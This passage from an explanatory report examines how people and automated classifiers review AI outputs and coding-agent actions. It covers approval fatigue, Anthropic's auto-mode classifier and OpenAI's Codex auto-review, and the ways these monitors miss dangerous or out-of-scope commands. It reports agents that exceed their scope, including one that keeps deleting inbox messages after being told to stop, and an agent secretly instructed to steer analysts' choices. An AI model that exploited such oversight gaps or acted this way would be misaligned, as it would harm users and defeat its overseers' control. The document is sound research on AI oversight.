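Signal detection theory gives an idea of how strongly rarity should affect a reviewer who behaves sensibly. Suppose a clerk's impressions of correct claims follow a bell curve, and impressions of wrong claims follow another whose centre lies two standard deviations higher. Suppose also that a missed error and a wrongful override each cost $400. To keep the total cost as low as possible, the clerk should change a claim only if the impression it gives is at least (1 − p)/p times as likely for a wrong claim as for a correct one. This ratio is 1 if half of the claims are wrong and 49 if 2% are. The clerk's catch rate is then

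Φ(m/2 − ln((1 − p)/p) / m)

where m is the distance between the two centres, here 2, and Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations from its centre.

| Share of claims that are wrong | Errors caught | Correct claims wrongly changed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% |
| 20% | 62% | 4.5% |
| 4% | 28% | 0.5% |
| 2% | 17% | 0.2% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 0.01% |

The clerk in every row is alert, diligent and equally skilled. The catch rate falls because, when almost all claims are correct, most of those that look slightly suspicious are correct too.

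The rows for 20%, 4% and 0.5% correspond to the insurer's three risk bands. Reviewing the middle band pays for itself only if clerks catch at least 31% of its errors, and this clerk would catch 28%. An insurer that applies the catch rate measured on its riskiest claims to the other bands may therefore lose money on reviews. The criterion also depends on what mistakes cost. If a missed error costs ten times as much as a wrongful override, the same clerk should catch 58% of errors at a 2% error rate, while wrongly changing 3.6% of the correct claims.

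As the model improves, errors become rarer, which increases the misses that Wolfe and colleagues found. Vigilance also suffers, because people in vigilance experiments detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rarer. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1969 experiment in which Baddeley and Colquhoun varied the share of targets between 2% and 36%, and both correct detections and false reports rose with that share.

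As a system makes fewer errors, automation bias should grow because checking finds a mistake less often. A clerk who checks every claim finds a mistake in about one in five at a 20% error rate, but only one in fifty at 2%. Complacency should also grow, because failures become too rare to remind reviewers that the system can fail. The evidence for these last two effects is less direct, because Parasuraman and colleagues found that steady reliability lowered detection, not that higher reliability did.

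Results can improve even when the reviewer catches a smaller share of errors. Suppose a new model cuts the error rate from 10% to 2%. In the calculation above, the clerk's catch rate falls from 46% to 17%, but the share of claims with an uncaught error still falls from 5.4% to 1.7%. The danger is that the insurer assumes its old catch rate still holds and expects uncaught errors in only 1.1% of claims instead of 1.7%.

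### Alerts that are mostly false

Reviewers who learn that most alerts are false start to dismiss them, including the true ones. The share of alerts that point to a real error is the alert's predictive value:

predictive value = p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × a)

Here h is the share of wrong outputs that set off the alert, and a is the share of correct outputs that do.

Suppose an alert flags 90% of wrong claims and 10% of correct ones. Out of 10,000 claims with a 2% error rate, it flags 180 wrong claims and 980 correct ones, so its predictive value is about 16%. If a better model cuts the error rate to 0.5%, the same alert flags 45 wrong claims and 995 correct ones, and its predictive value drops to 4.3%. A clerk who dismissed every alert unread would now be right 96% of the time. To restore the old predictive value, the insurer would have to cut the share of correct claims it flags from 10%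 to about 2.5%. According to Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, people commonly stop using automated aids because designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the problem is.

Hospital prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, drug interactions and unusual doses. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) found that clinicians overrode 53% of alerts, but judged about half of the overrides it examined to be appropriate. A high override rate therefore reflects the quality of the alerts more than the care doctors take, although doctors who have dismissed many useless warnings are likely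 to read the next one less carefully.

### Losing skill and losing track

The causes described so far affect even people who know how to do the job, but Bainbridge pointed out that automation can also erode that knowledge. Physical skills fade without practice, and people retrieve knowledge less easily when they rarely use it. An operator who has only watched an automated plant for years may in practice be inexperienced. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge thought the first generation of automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire those skills.

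People who aren't doing the work also lose situation awareness, the researchers' term for knowing the work's current state. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system gets no such preparation and has to make decisions with very little information. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

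Bainbridge therefore suggested that the most successful automated systems, which need people least often, may need the greatest investment in training their operators. If the insurer's clerks see only flagged claims, they no longer read hundreds of ordinary letters a week. After a few years, new clerks may not know what a normal bill from a given hospital looks like, and they need to know that to spot an abnormal one.

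*Ironies of Automation* argues mostly from general findings about skill and memory. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) provided more direct evidence in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a study of experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of patients before AI was introduced and in 22% afterwards. The study compared two periods without assigning doctors at random, so changes in patients or workload could account for some of the fall.

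### Does overseeing agents wear down the overseer?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They argue that prolonged use of AI weakens the abilities that oversight requires, or, as they put it, "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to pursue their own goals while approving an agent's steps, following its plan across several tools and predicting side effects. Agents produce material to review faster than anyone can read it, so people look for shortcuts.

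The paper reports no new experiment, but the research it reviews shows that people take such shortcuts. Experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code which passed its tests was correct. Other users took fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy. The evidence of lasting harm is thinner and comes largely from other activities, such as essay writing, where one study found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model. The claim that people catch fewer errors after months of supervising agents is an inference from these findings and older research on automation. It is plausible, but nobody has established it by measuring the same overseers over time.

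Mitchell and colleagues also infer a potential feedback loop, though they do not report observing it. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate their systems. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make careful review harder still. This loop requires developers to treat approvals as evidence of success without checking them against anything else, so independently measuring whether the approved actions were correct would break it.

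The paper answers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas the user of an agent has to keep up with a plan while the agent carries it out. This difference is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it isn't evidence that people will fail to adapt.

### When the trigger changes the reviewer

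Learning to defer assigns each case to the model or a person according to their expected errors. It assumes that the choice of cases doesn't affect how well the person performs. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in two stages.

In a set of chest X-rays, about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. Three standard methods for deferring cases to people each sent about 10% of all cases, including 38% to 48% of those with a collapsed lung. This is reasonable, since the model was trained on few such images and its predictions for them are less certain. But reviewers then see a much higher proportion of collapsed lungs than there was in the original cases.

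The second stage tested how an uneven mix of images affects people's accuracy. Pesenti and colleagues had 226 participants sort 150 images of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth". One group saw equal numbers of each, another saw 90% smooth galaxies and a third saw 90% non-smooth ones. Nobody told them the proportions or whether their answers were right. Participants classified 72% of smooth galaxies correctly in the balanced group, 62% when most galaxies were smooth and 79% when most were non-smooth. Non-smooth galaxies showed the same pattern, so people did worst on whichever kind was most common, the opposite of the low-prevalence effect.

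In the study's statistical model, the groups did not differ significantly overall, because the gain on the rare kind of galaxy offset the loss on the common kind. But the common kind made up 90% of the images, so the lopsided groups got 65% or 66% of their answers right, compared with 75% for the balanced group.

Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants expected a more even mix of answers. After a long run of the same answer, they may have felt that a change was due, as students do when five multiple-choice answers in a row have been "B". In the lopsided groups, switches that came after longer runs were more likely to be wrong. This analysis was exploratory, and the participants were amateurs who saw no AI suggestions, so results might differ in a claims office. If clerks assume that about half of the flagged claims are wrong when only 13% are, they may start changing correct amounts.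 Telling them the true share would be a simple precaution, although Pesenti and colleagues didn't test it.

### People who check well, and people who ignore good advice

Several of the same experiments support a more hopeful view of reviewers. Skitka's students responded correctly to 89 of 100 events with the flawed aid and 84 without it, because its help on ordinary events outweighed the new errors it caused. Participants in the 1993 flight simulation monitored well when they had no other task. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments in which people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline in performance, although they missed signals throughout. In another experiment, hundreds of practice trials made the task almost automatic, and performance then stayed stable. People who first trained with frequent signals also did better later, even when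 signals became rare. This is a reason to start new clerks on batches with many errors.

People can also trust a system too little. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which computer assistance made results worse, because the operator made every decision anyway and checking the computer only added work. She also knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night to stop operators from switching the process to manual. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than on a human forecaster, even when they had seen it do better. The same clerk at the insurer could trust the system too much and then too little, approving claims too readily for months, then catching one glaring misreading and starting to change amounts that were right.

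## Approving the actions of AI agents

The reviewers described so far check one output per case, such as the amount of a claim. An AI agent takes many actions on one task, and some of them change files, delete records or send messages. Makers of coding agents, which write and run software, at first required a person to approve almost every such action.

### Why one task produces dozens of prompts

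The language model inside an agent only generates text. To act, it writes a request, such as a command to delete a folder, and the program around the model carries it out. The program can therefore pause before anything happens. If its settings require permission for that kind of action, it shows the user the command in a permission prompt and waits. The user can approve the command, refuse it or tell the program not to ask about similar commands again. This prompt is a gate because the agent can't proceed without an answer.

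Approval prompts add up because agents work in small steps. To fix one bug, an agent may search the files, edit two of them, run the tests, install a missing package and run the tests again. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Each user instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes to over 100. A typical session had about four instructions, or roughly 40 actions. Under the original settings, Claude Code needed permission to run a command or change a file, but not to read one.

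An approval prompt often gives the user little information about what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it studied. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt displayed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking request to run "setup.py" allows any code in that script to run.

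### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well people review an agent's actions. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to a classifier, a language model that decides whether an action may go ahead.

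The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), the low catch rate used in the insurer's calculations. The classifier stopped 937 (89%).

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier stopped it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

If the testers and the classifier had both reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone, or about one more for every 175 dangerous commands. The testers stopped 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but 5% of those it allowed, so the commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

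The testers also did worse as sessions went on. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue would produce this kind of drop, which resembles the decline in attention during a long watch. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when each tester would see the dangerous command, so part of the drop could be because testers who clicked quickly from the start were more likely to reach 50 prompts.

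Figures from ordinary use suggest that habit plays a part outside the laboratory. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of habit, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if 99% were harmless. But the same population of users rejects 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, so they do push back when they care about the question. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had also written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

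Developers describe their own habits more favorably. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

### A second model as first reviewer

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how Anthropic addresses approval fatigue. In auto mode, the classifier from the experiment takes over most of the user's approvals. Read-only actions run without a check, and so do edits to files inside the project, because the user can review them later in version history. Other actions, including most shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so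 a persuasive but wrong justification can't affect the decision.

The classifier has two stages. A fast filter, which Anthropic tuned to block when in doubt, lets most actions through. A slower stage then reasons about each action the filter flagged before deciding whether to block it. On 10,000 real actions from sessions run by Anthropic's staff, the filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, while the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. But adding the second stage also raised the share of bad actions that the system missed, from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted.

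The classifier is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending code or passwords to an outside destination, however the user phrases the request. A user who wants to do one of these has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own absolute prohibitions.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person for approval. This reserves human attention for agents that are blocked repeatedly.

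False alarms do much less harm when blocks go to the agent first rather than to a person. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the classifier has the error rates above. Out of 10,000 actions, it would block about eight of the ten dangerous ones and 40 harmless ones, so five blocks in six would be mistakes. A person who had to judge all 48 would soon start approving them without checking. The agent loses only a little time on another attempt, although a wrong block may still leave the user worse off if there is no other way to do the task.

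Anthropic began making auto mode the default on individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode has been the starting mode on every plan since version 2.1.283 for interactive sessions in a terminal or the code editor VS Code. Users and administrators can still choose manual approval.

OpenAI released a comparable system for Codex, its coding agent, in April 2026. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can edit certain files and run local commands but has no network access by default. Only actions that would reach outside the sandbox need approval, and a separate agent now reviews them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the other 720 would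 each have interrupted a user. The reviewing agent approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, so only three cases reached a person.

OpenAI's reviewer refused the action in 90.3% of synthetic cases where an agent overstepped its instructions. According to the product's documentation, *Auto-review*, the system interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews. A user can override a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer may refuse it again. OpenAI warns that the system does not guarantee security and reviews only actions for which the agent requests permission to cross the boundary.

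### How much the experiment proves

Anthropic has an interest in the result because it sells Claude Code, and its customers get more from an agent that seldom stops. Nobody outside the company has repeated the experiment. The testers were also working on somebody else's code in an environment where a mistake would not hurt them. A developer whose own database is at risk may read prompts more carefully. But the testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, which could have made them more careful than usual.

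Even so, these doubts are unlikely to explain the whole gap. If real developers stopped three times as many of the commands as the testers did, they would still stop only 41%, less than half the classifier's share.

The 89% is harder to interpret for daily use because each session contained one planted command that was clearly dangerous, whereas a real agent is more likely to do something that looks reasonable but goes slightly too far. Anthropic's 52 real cases are closer to this, but with so few cases, the measured miss rate of 17% is compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 30%. Some of those cases were collected because an employee had refused the action, so they include errors that a person caught.

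The experiment also compares only catch rates, and a reviewer who refused every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused in the study.

Anthropic's second comparison adds little to the experiment. It covers real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, and a language model graded the harm in each. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and Anthropic advises them to review high-stakes changes to production systems (the live systems that customers depend on) themselves. When users follow this advice, the manual group gets the riskiest work. Both percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged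 in each mode.

Independent tests are less favourable to automated reviewers. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier version of auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) then ran three agents on the same set of 128 maintenance tasks. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files but does not say whose. The answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the agent proposes to delete a colleague's, and the automated reviewer approves.

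| Agent | Out-of-scope actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% | 37% |
| Codex | 93% | 10% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 31% |

Yang and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that the reviewers could tell the two kinds of action apart. Using stronger models as reviewers didn't consistently help. The requests were designed to be difficult, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary work, but they show a weakness that a test with obviously dangerous commands can't reveal. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read, so the reviewers had no way to know it.

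### What the person knows

The best reason to keep a person at this point is that the user knows whose files they meant. Anthropic's own analysis of the classifier's misses supports this. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For instance, one user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request), and only the user could say whether that allowed the agent to overwrite the project's history.

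People can also do far better than 13.6% when the task suits them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 60% of these oversteps and allowed 94% of the necessary actions. They faced only 18 prompts, each prompt described the action in plain language, and oversteps were common, making up more than a third of the actions. The experiment can't separate the effects of these conditions.

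For another group in the same study, a model approved eight of the actions and passed ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Participants approved those seven 46% of the time. An automated first reviewer that finds every bad action is of limited use if the person reviewing after it approves nearly half of them. Some of these approvals may have been sensible, though. Most people were happy for the assistant to phone the airport and confirm a flight, which Yan counted as going beyond the task.

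The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a 2026 incident, outside any experiment, in which a human reviewer refused a harmful change that an AI agent had proposed to a public software project. People who maintain a project know what belongs in it and can take time over a proposed change, unlike testers clicking through prompts in unfamiliar code.

Anthropic accepts part of this argument. It calls auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes similar limits set by some of its customers. An engineer at the software company Gusto verifies every action by hand when an agent is working on production systems. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

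### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users tend to move from a gate to a switch by themselves. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as Blockchain News reports, found that new users of Claude Code let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions behind them, the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does after one instruction.)

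Approving fewer actions doesn't necessarily mean supervising less. Of the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 69% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary. But the figures don't show whether the interruptions came in time or prevented harm. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they give agents harder tasks, which go wrong more often. And Anthropic cautions, in a passage The Greek Courier reprinted, that automatic approval may have risen partly because users changed the default settings to suit their preferences.

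Interrupting an agent works when it goes wrong over several steps, because the user has time to notice. It is poor protection against a single command that deletes a database in a second. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. The surrounding software has to enforce an approval requirement, because an agent can ignore an instruction given in a chat.

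### Plan, boundary or single action

With a permission prompt, the user approves or rejects a single action, which is usually what they are least able to judge. In Anthropic's session data, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that most approval prompts in current products consist of a raw command on one line, the least informative form.

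People reject 39% of plans, probably in part because they already make decisions at that level. A rejection may only mean that the user wanted something else, so the figure doesn't measure how well people spot dangers. Plans also leave out details, so an agent following a good plan, such as "Delete the old experiment files", could still delete a colleague's work.

A boundary stated at the start covers those details without a prompt for each one. Yang and colleagues added a statement to each request that limited the agent's scope, for example to files in the development environment that belonged to a particular person and component. Reviewers then missed 8–26% of the 132 actions that had broken unstated rules, down from 67–92%, and blocked fewer permitted actions. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the statements included, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. Adding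 a statement helped more than using a stronger reviewer, but the statements came from the answer key, so they were more complete than most users would manage.

Software such as a sandbox can enforce some boundaries without a model, so those boundaries hold even when the agent or its reviewer misjudges a case. OpenAI advises users who get too many approval requests for harmless actions to adjust the sandbox narrowly instead of training the reviewer to approve them.

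A boundary helps only if it settles in advance whether the agent may act. In Yan's study, a third group set a rule beforehand for each of four kinds of action: spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. The options were "allow", "ask" and "never", and participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. This group blocked only 40% of the actions that went too far, the lowest share of the three groups. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 that got through. Choosing "never" for private information would have stopped two of the seven such actions each participant faced without hindering the task, but only ten of the 35 participants did so.

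People then approve individually only the few actions that are irreversible or fall outside the boundary, and whose effect the prompt can state plainly. Fewer prompts are not enough by themselves, since Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session. If the insurer gives an agent an entire claim to handle, a clerk could approve its plan to request missing documents, the payment software could limit the agent's payments, and only decisions such as fraud reports would still need approval one by one.

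## Showing a case so that the reviewer judges it independently

A clerk who reviews a refused claim usually sees the model's recommendation before the hospital's letter, and so starts with a conclusion and reasons for it. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) measured how far an AI agent's preferences can steer experts when neither available choice is a mistake.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

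Fifty professional analysts spent about an hour with Claude Code evaluating an advice programme for a fictional farming cooperative. The board wanted to extend the programme to all farms if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, and to end it otherwise, but hadn't defined productivity. Each analyst had to make four choices about method before reaching a recommendation, any of which could change the estimate by several percentage points.

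For each analyst and each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to make the strongest honest case for that option. It could not invent data or hide results, and it could change its position if the evidence clearly contradicted it. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, describes the options, and the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *现实版“思想钢印”* (2026), gives the results for each choice:

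| Choice | Options | Analysts who took the agent's side |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weight of each farm | Equal, or by production | 90% |
| Comparison | Change before and after joining, or levels with statistical adjustment | 82% |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms, or all members | 81% |

Analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. If the agent had had no influence, the figure would have been about 50%, because the coin flips were unrelated to the analysts' preferences. About 86% chose an option when the agent favoured it and about 14% when it favoured the other, a difference of 72 percentage points (95% confidence interval 60 to 83).

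A fifth coin flip set the agent's preference on the final recommendation, but this preference had less effect than the earlier ones. When the agent favoured extending the programme, 54% of analysts recommended extending it, compared with 36% when the agent opposed this, a gap that could be due to chance (p = 0.069). By then, the analysts already had an estimate above or below the board's threshold, so they had little left to decide. But in an exploratory analysis, the agent's preferences on the four earlier choices alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the programme. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. A manager who reviewed only the final recommendation would have stepped in after most of the agent's influence had occurred.

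The analysts remembered most of their choices accurately, and just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and 15% mentioned the agent. They were asked why they had chosen one option over the other, not where their reasons came from, so those who left out the agent weren't necessarily denying its influence. Those who had followed the agent on all four choices were about as confident as the others, with average ratings of 71 and 73 out of 100. The Transmitter describes a similar result from before AI agents, in which manipulated listing prices swayed real estate agents' valuations as much as students', but the real estate agents largely denied it.

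The agent also appeared to improve the work. Reviewers who didn't know which analyses had used AI found serious flaws in three of the 50 done with the agent and six of the 11 done without it. The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without. The people who worked without AI had chosen to, so they may have differed in other ways, but the result is a reason to be careful about simply removing the agent.

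The German trade publication KIberblick, in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), lists the study's main limits. The agent had instructions to argue for one side, the study used a single task with artificial data, and the analysts knew the statistical methods but not farming. Nearly a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. The trial also can't distinguish analysts persuaded by a good argument from those who just went along with it. A 72-point effect is still unlikely to be a fluke, but an agent without such instructions might push less hard, and experts in their own field might resist more. Within this group, neither more experience, more education nor less trust in AI clearly helped, according to the Chinese news site IT之家, in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026).

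### Why a judgment call is harder to oversee than an error

If a model reads $1,480 as $1,840, anyone with the letter can show that it is wrong. But suppose a policy excludes conditions that existed before cover began, and a patient who once had mild knee pain now needs a knee operation. Two competent clerks could decide this claim differently without either making an error. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) observes that such decisions depend on the experience and values of whoever makes them.

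The catch rate has no meaning for these claims because there is no wrong output to catch, so the insurer can't measure it with seeded errors. An auditor who reads the file will find a defensible decision. The clerk gets no feedback either, because no later event proves the decision right or wrong.

Taken together, the decisions can still produce a result the insurer would not have chosen. Clerks who decide alone have different biases, which partly cancel out, but a model tends to lean the same way each time. When Herdagdelen and colleagues ran the agent without an assigned preference, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Suppose the insurer's clerks would refuse 50 of 100 borderline claims, and a new model always favours refusal. If its influence were as strong as in the trial, the clerks would refuse 86. No single file would look wrong, so to detect the change the insurer would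 have to compare refusal rates between clerks who see the recommendation and clerks who don't.

### Recording a view first

In commit-first review, the clerk reads the case and records a decision before the screen shows the model's decision. The clerk therefore starts from their own reading, and the insurer can count how often clerks change their decisions after seeing the model's.

On 77% of the choices, the agent stated its side before the analysts had taken one. In the 38 cases where an analyst stated a preference first, the analyst switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% of the time when it agreed. One analyst studied the material for over 40 minutes and wrote a detailed plan, then dropped two of its main choices when the agent argued against them. So recording a view first does not guarantee independent judgment, although these analysts had made no formal commitment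 and nobody asked them to justify switching.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) is a better test of the order. In the study, 19 veterinary radiologists examined X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record provisional findings before seeing the AI's output agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. The extra step didn't lengthen their work.

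For the insurer, commit-first review may raise wrongful overrides along with the catch rate. Suppose it raises the catch rate from 40% to 60% but also raises wrongful overrides from 1% to 3% of correct outputs, and every mistake costs $400. If p is the chance that an output is wrong, the higher catch rate saves $80 × p per claim and the extra overrides cost $8 × (1 − p), so commit-first review is better only where p is above about 9%. On those figures, the insurer should use it only for claims in the top risk band.

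### Delaying the suggestion and forcing reflection

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, popularized this kind of design as "cognitive forcing". In their experiment, 199 online participants used advice from a simulated AI to choose healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. People agreed with wrong advice less often with these designs than with screens that showed the advice and an explanation immediately. They rated the most effective designs worst, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. Cognitive forcing may therefore be least effective for clerks who don't enjoy such thinking, even though they need the most help.

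A button that reveals the suggestion on request may be too weak for hard cases. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people, who could always decline to answer. The researchers chose difficult questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Access to the advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers, whether the advice appeared automatically or only on request. People with access were right about a third as often as people without it, and nearly twice as confident. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for mistakes helped, but people with access still declined far less often than those without it.

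All the advice in the experiments was wrong, so they don't measure how much good advice helps. They are still a reason to hide the model's suggestion until the clerk has answered, and to offer "can't tell from this file" as an answer. An unsure clerk who can only choose "pay" or "refuse" will rely on the model's suggestion to decide.

Permanently withholding the suggestion would also discard whatever the model gets right, such as a clause on page nine that the clerk missed. For most claims it makes more sense to delay the suggestion until the clerk has formed a first opinion. The main drawback is the time the clerk spends forming it.

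### Uncertainty, explanations and evidence

Showing uncertainty is meant to help reviewers see where to look harder. Kim and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less and answered more accurately. Less personal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. Some overreliance remained with both wordings.

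The insurer should calibrate the score before displaying it, but a confident error will still look safe to the clerk. Instead of a percentage, the screen could show a frequency the clerk can picture, such as "about one in eight decisions like this turned out to be wrong".

Explanations may not help a reviewer spot a wrong answer, because a language model can produce fluent reasons for wrong answers as well as right ones. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

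*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) offers a plausible reason for such results. In the study, 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. How often they followed wrong advice depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to understand and how much money was at stake. People seem to weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it. If so, an explanation reduces overreliance when it makes checking much easier than doing the task again, and otherwise mostly makes the advice more persuasive.

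The insurer can place a cropped image of the line in the letter beside the model's amount of $1,840, so that the clerk sees the mismatch in a second or two. A paragraph explaining why the model chose that amount would give the clerk nothing to check. The crop is easy to produce if the software records where each value came from. If the model took the value from the wrong line, the image and the number will still match, so the clerk needs to see enough of the page to tell what the line refers to.

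### Arguments for both sides

No line in the letter settles whether old knee pain counts as the same condition, so it would help the clerk to see the best case for the other answer. The agent in the analysts' trial rarely explained why a competent person might choose the other option, and on 39% of the choices the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents give the strongest argument for each option or ask for the user's view first, but they didn't test either approach.

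The nearest experiment used questions with right answers. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) asked judges about a text they had not read. When one expert argued for a single answer, which was correct half of the time, the judges were right 74% of the time. When two experts argued for opposite answers, the judges were right 84% of the time, and the exchanges were about a third shorter. Two-sided argument therefore needn't take longer to read. Accuracy can't be measured for judgment calls, so a successful test would have to show that decisions depend less on which side the model favours.

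Reviewers can ask for the case against a choice only if they know about the choice. Pipeline Mag's *Showing Users an Agent's Hidden Decisions Costs Effort* (2026) describes two studies this year, one involving Google DeepMind, that showed users the decisions an agent had made without asking. Users deferred less and considered more alternatives, but review took more time or mental effort. The article is AI-generated and gives few details, and neither study involved real stakes, so this is only a lead. Turner proposes a version that takes almost no effort to try, a standing instruction that the agent must list its choices and say why a competent analyst might choose differently.

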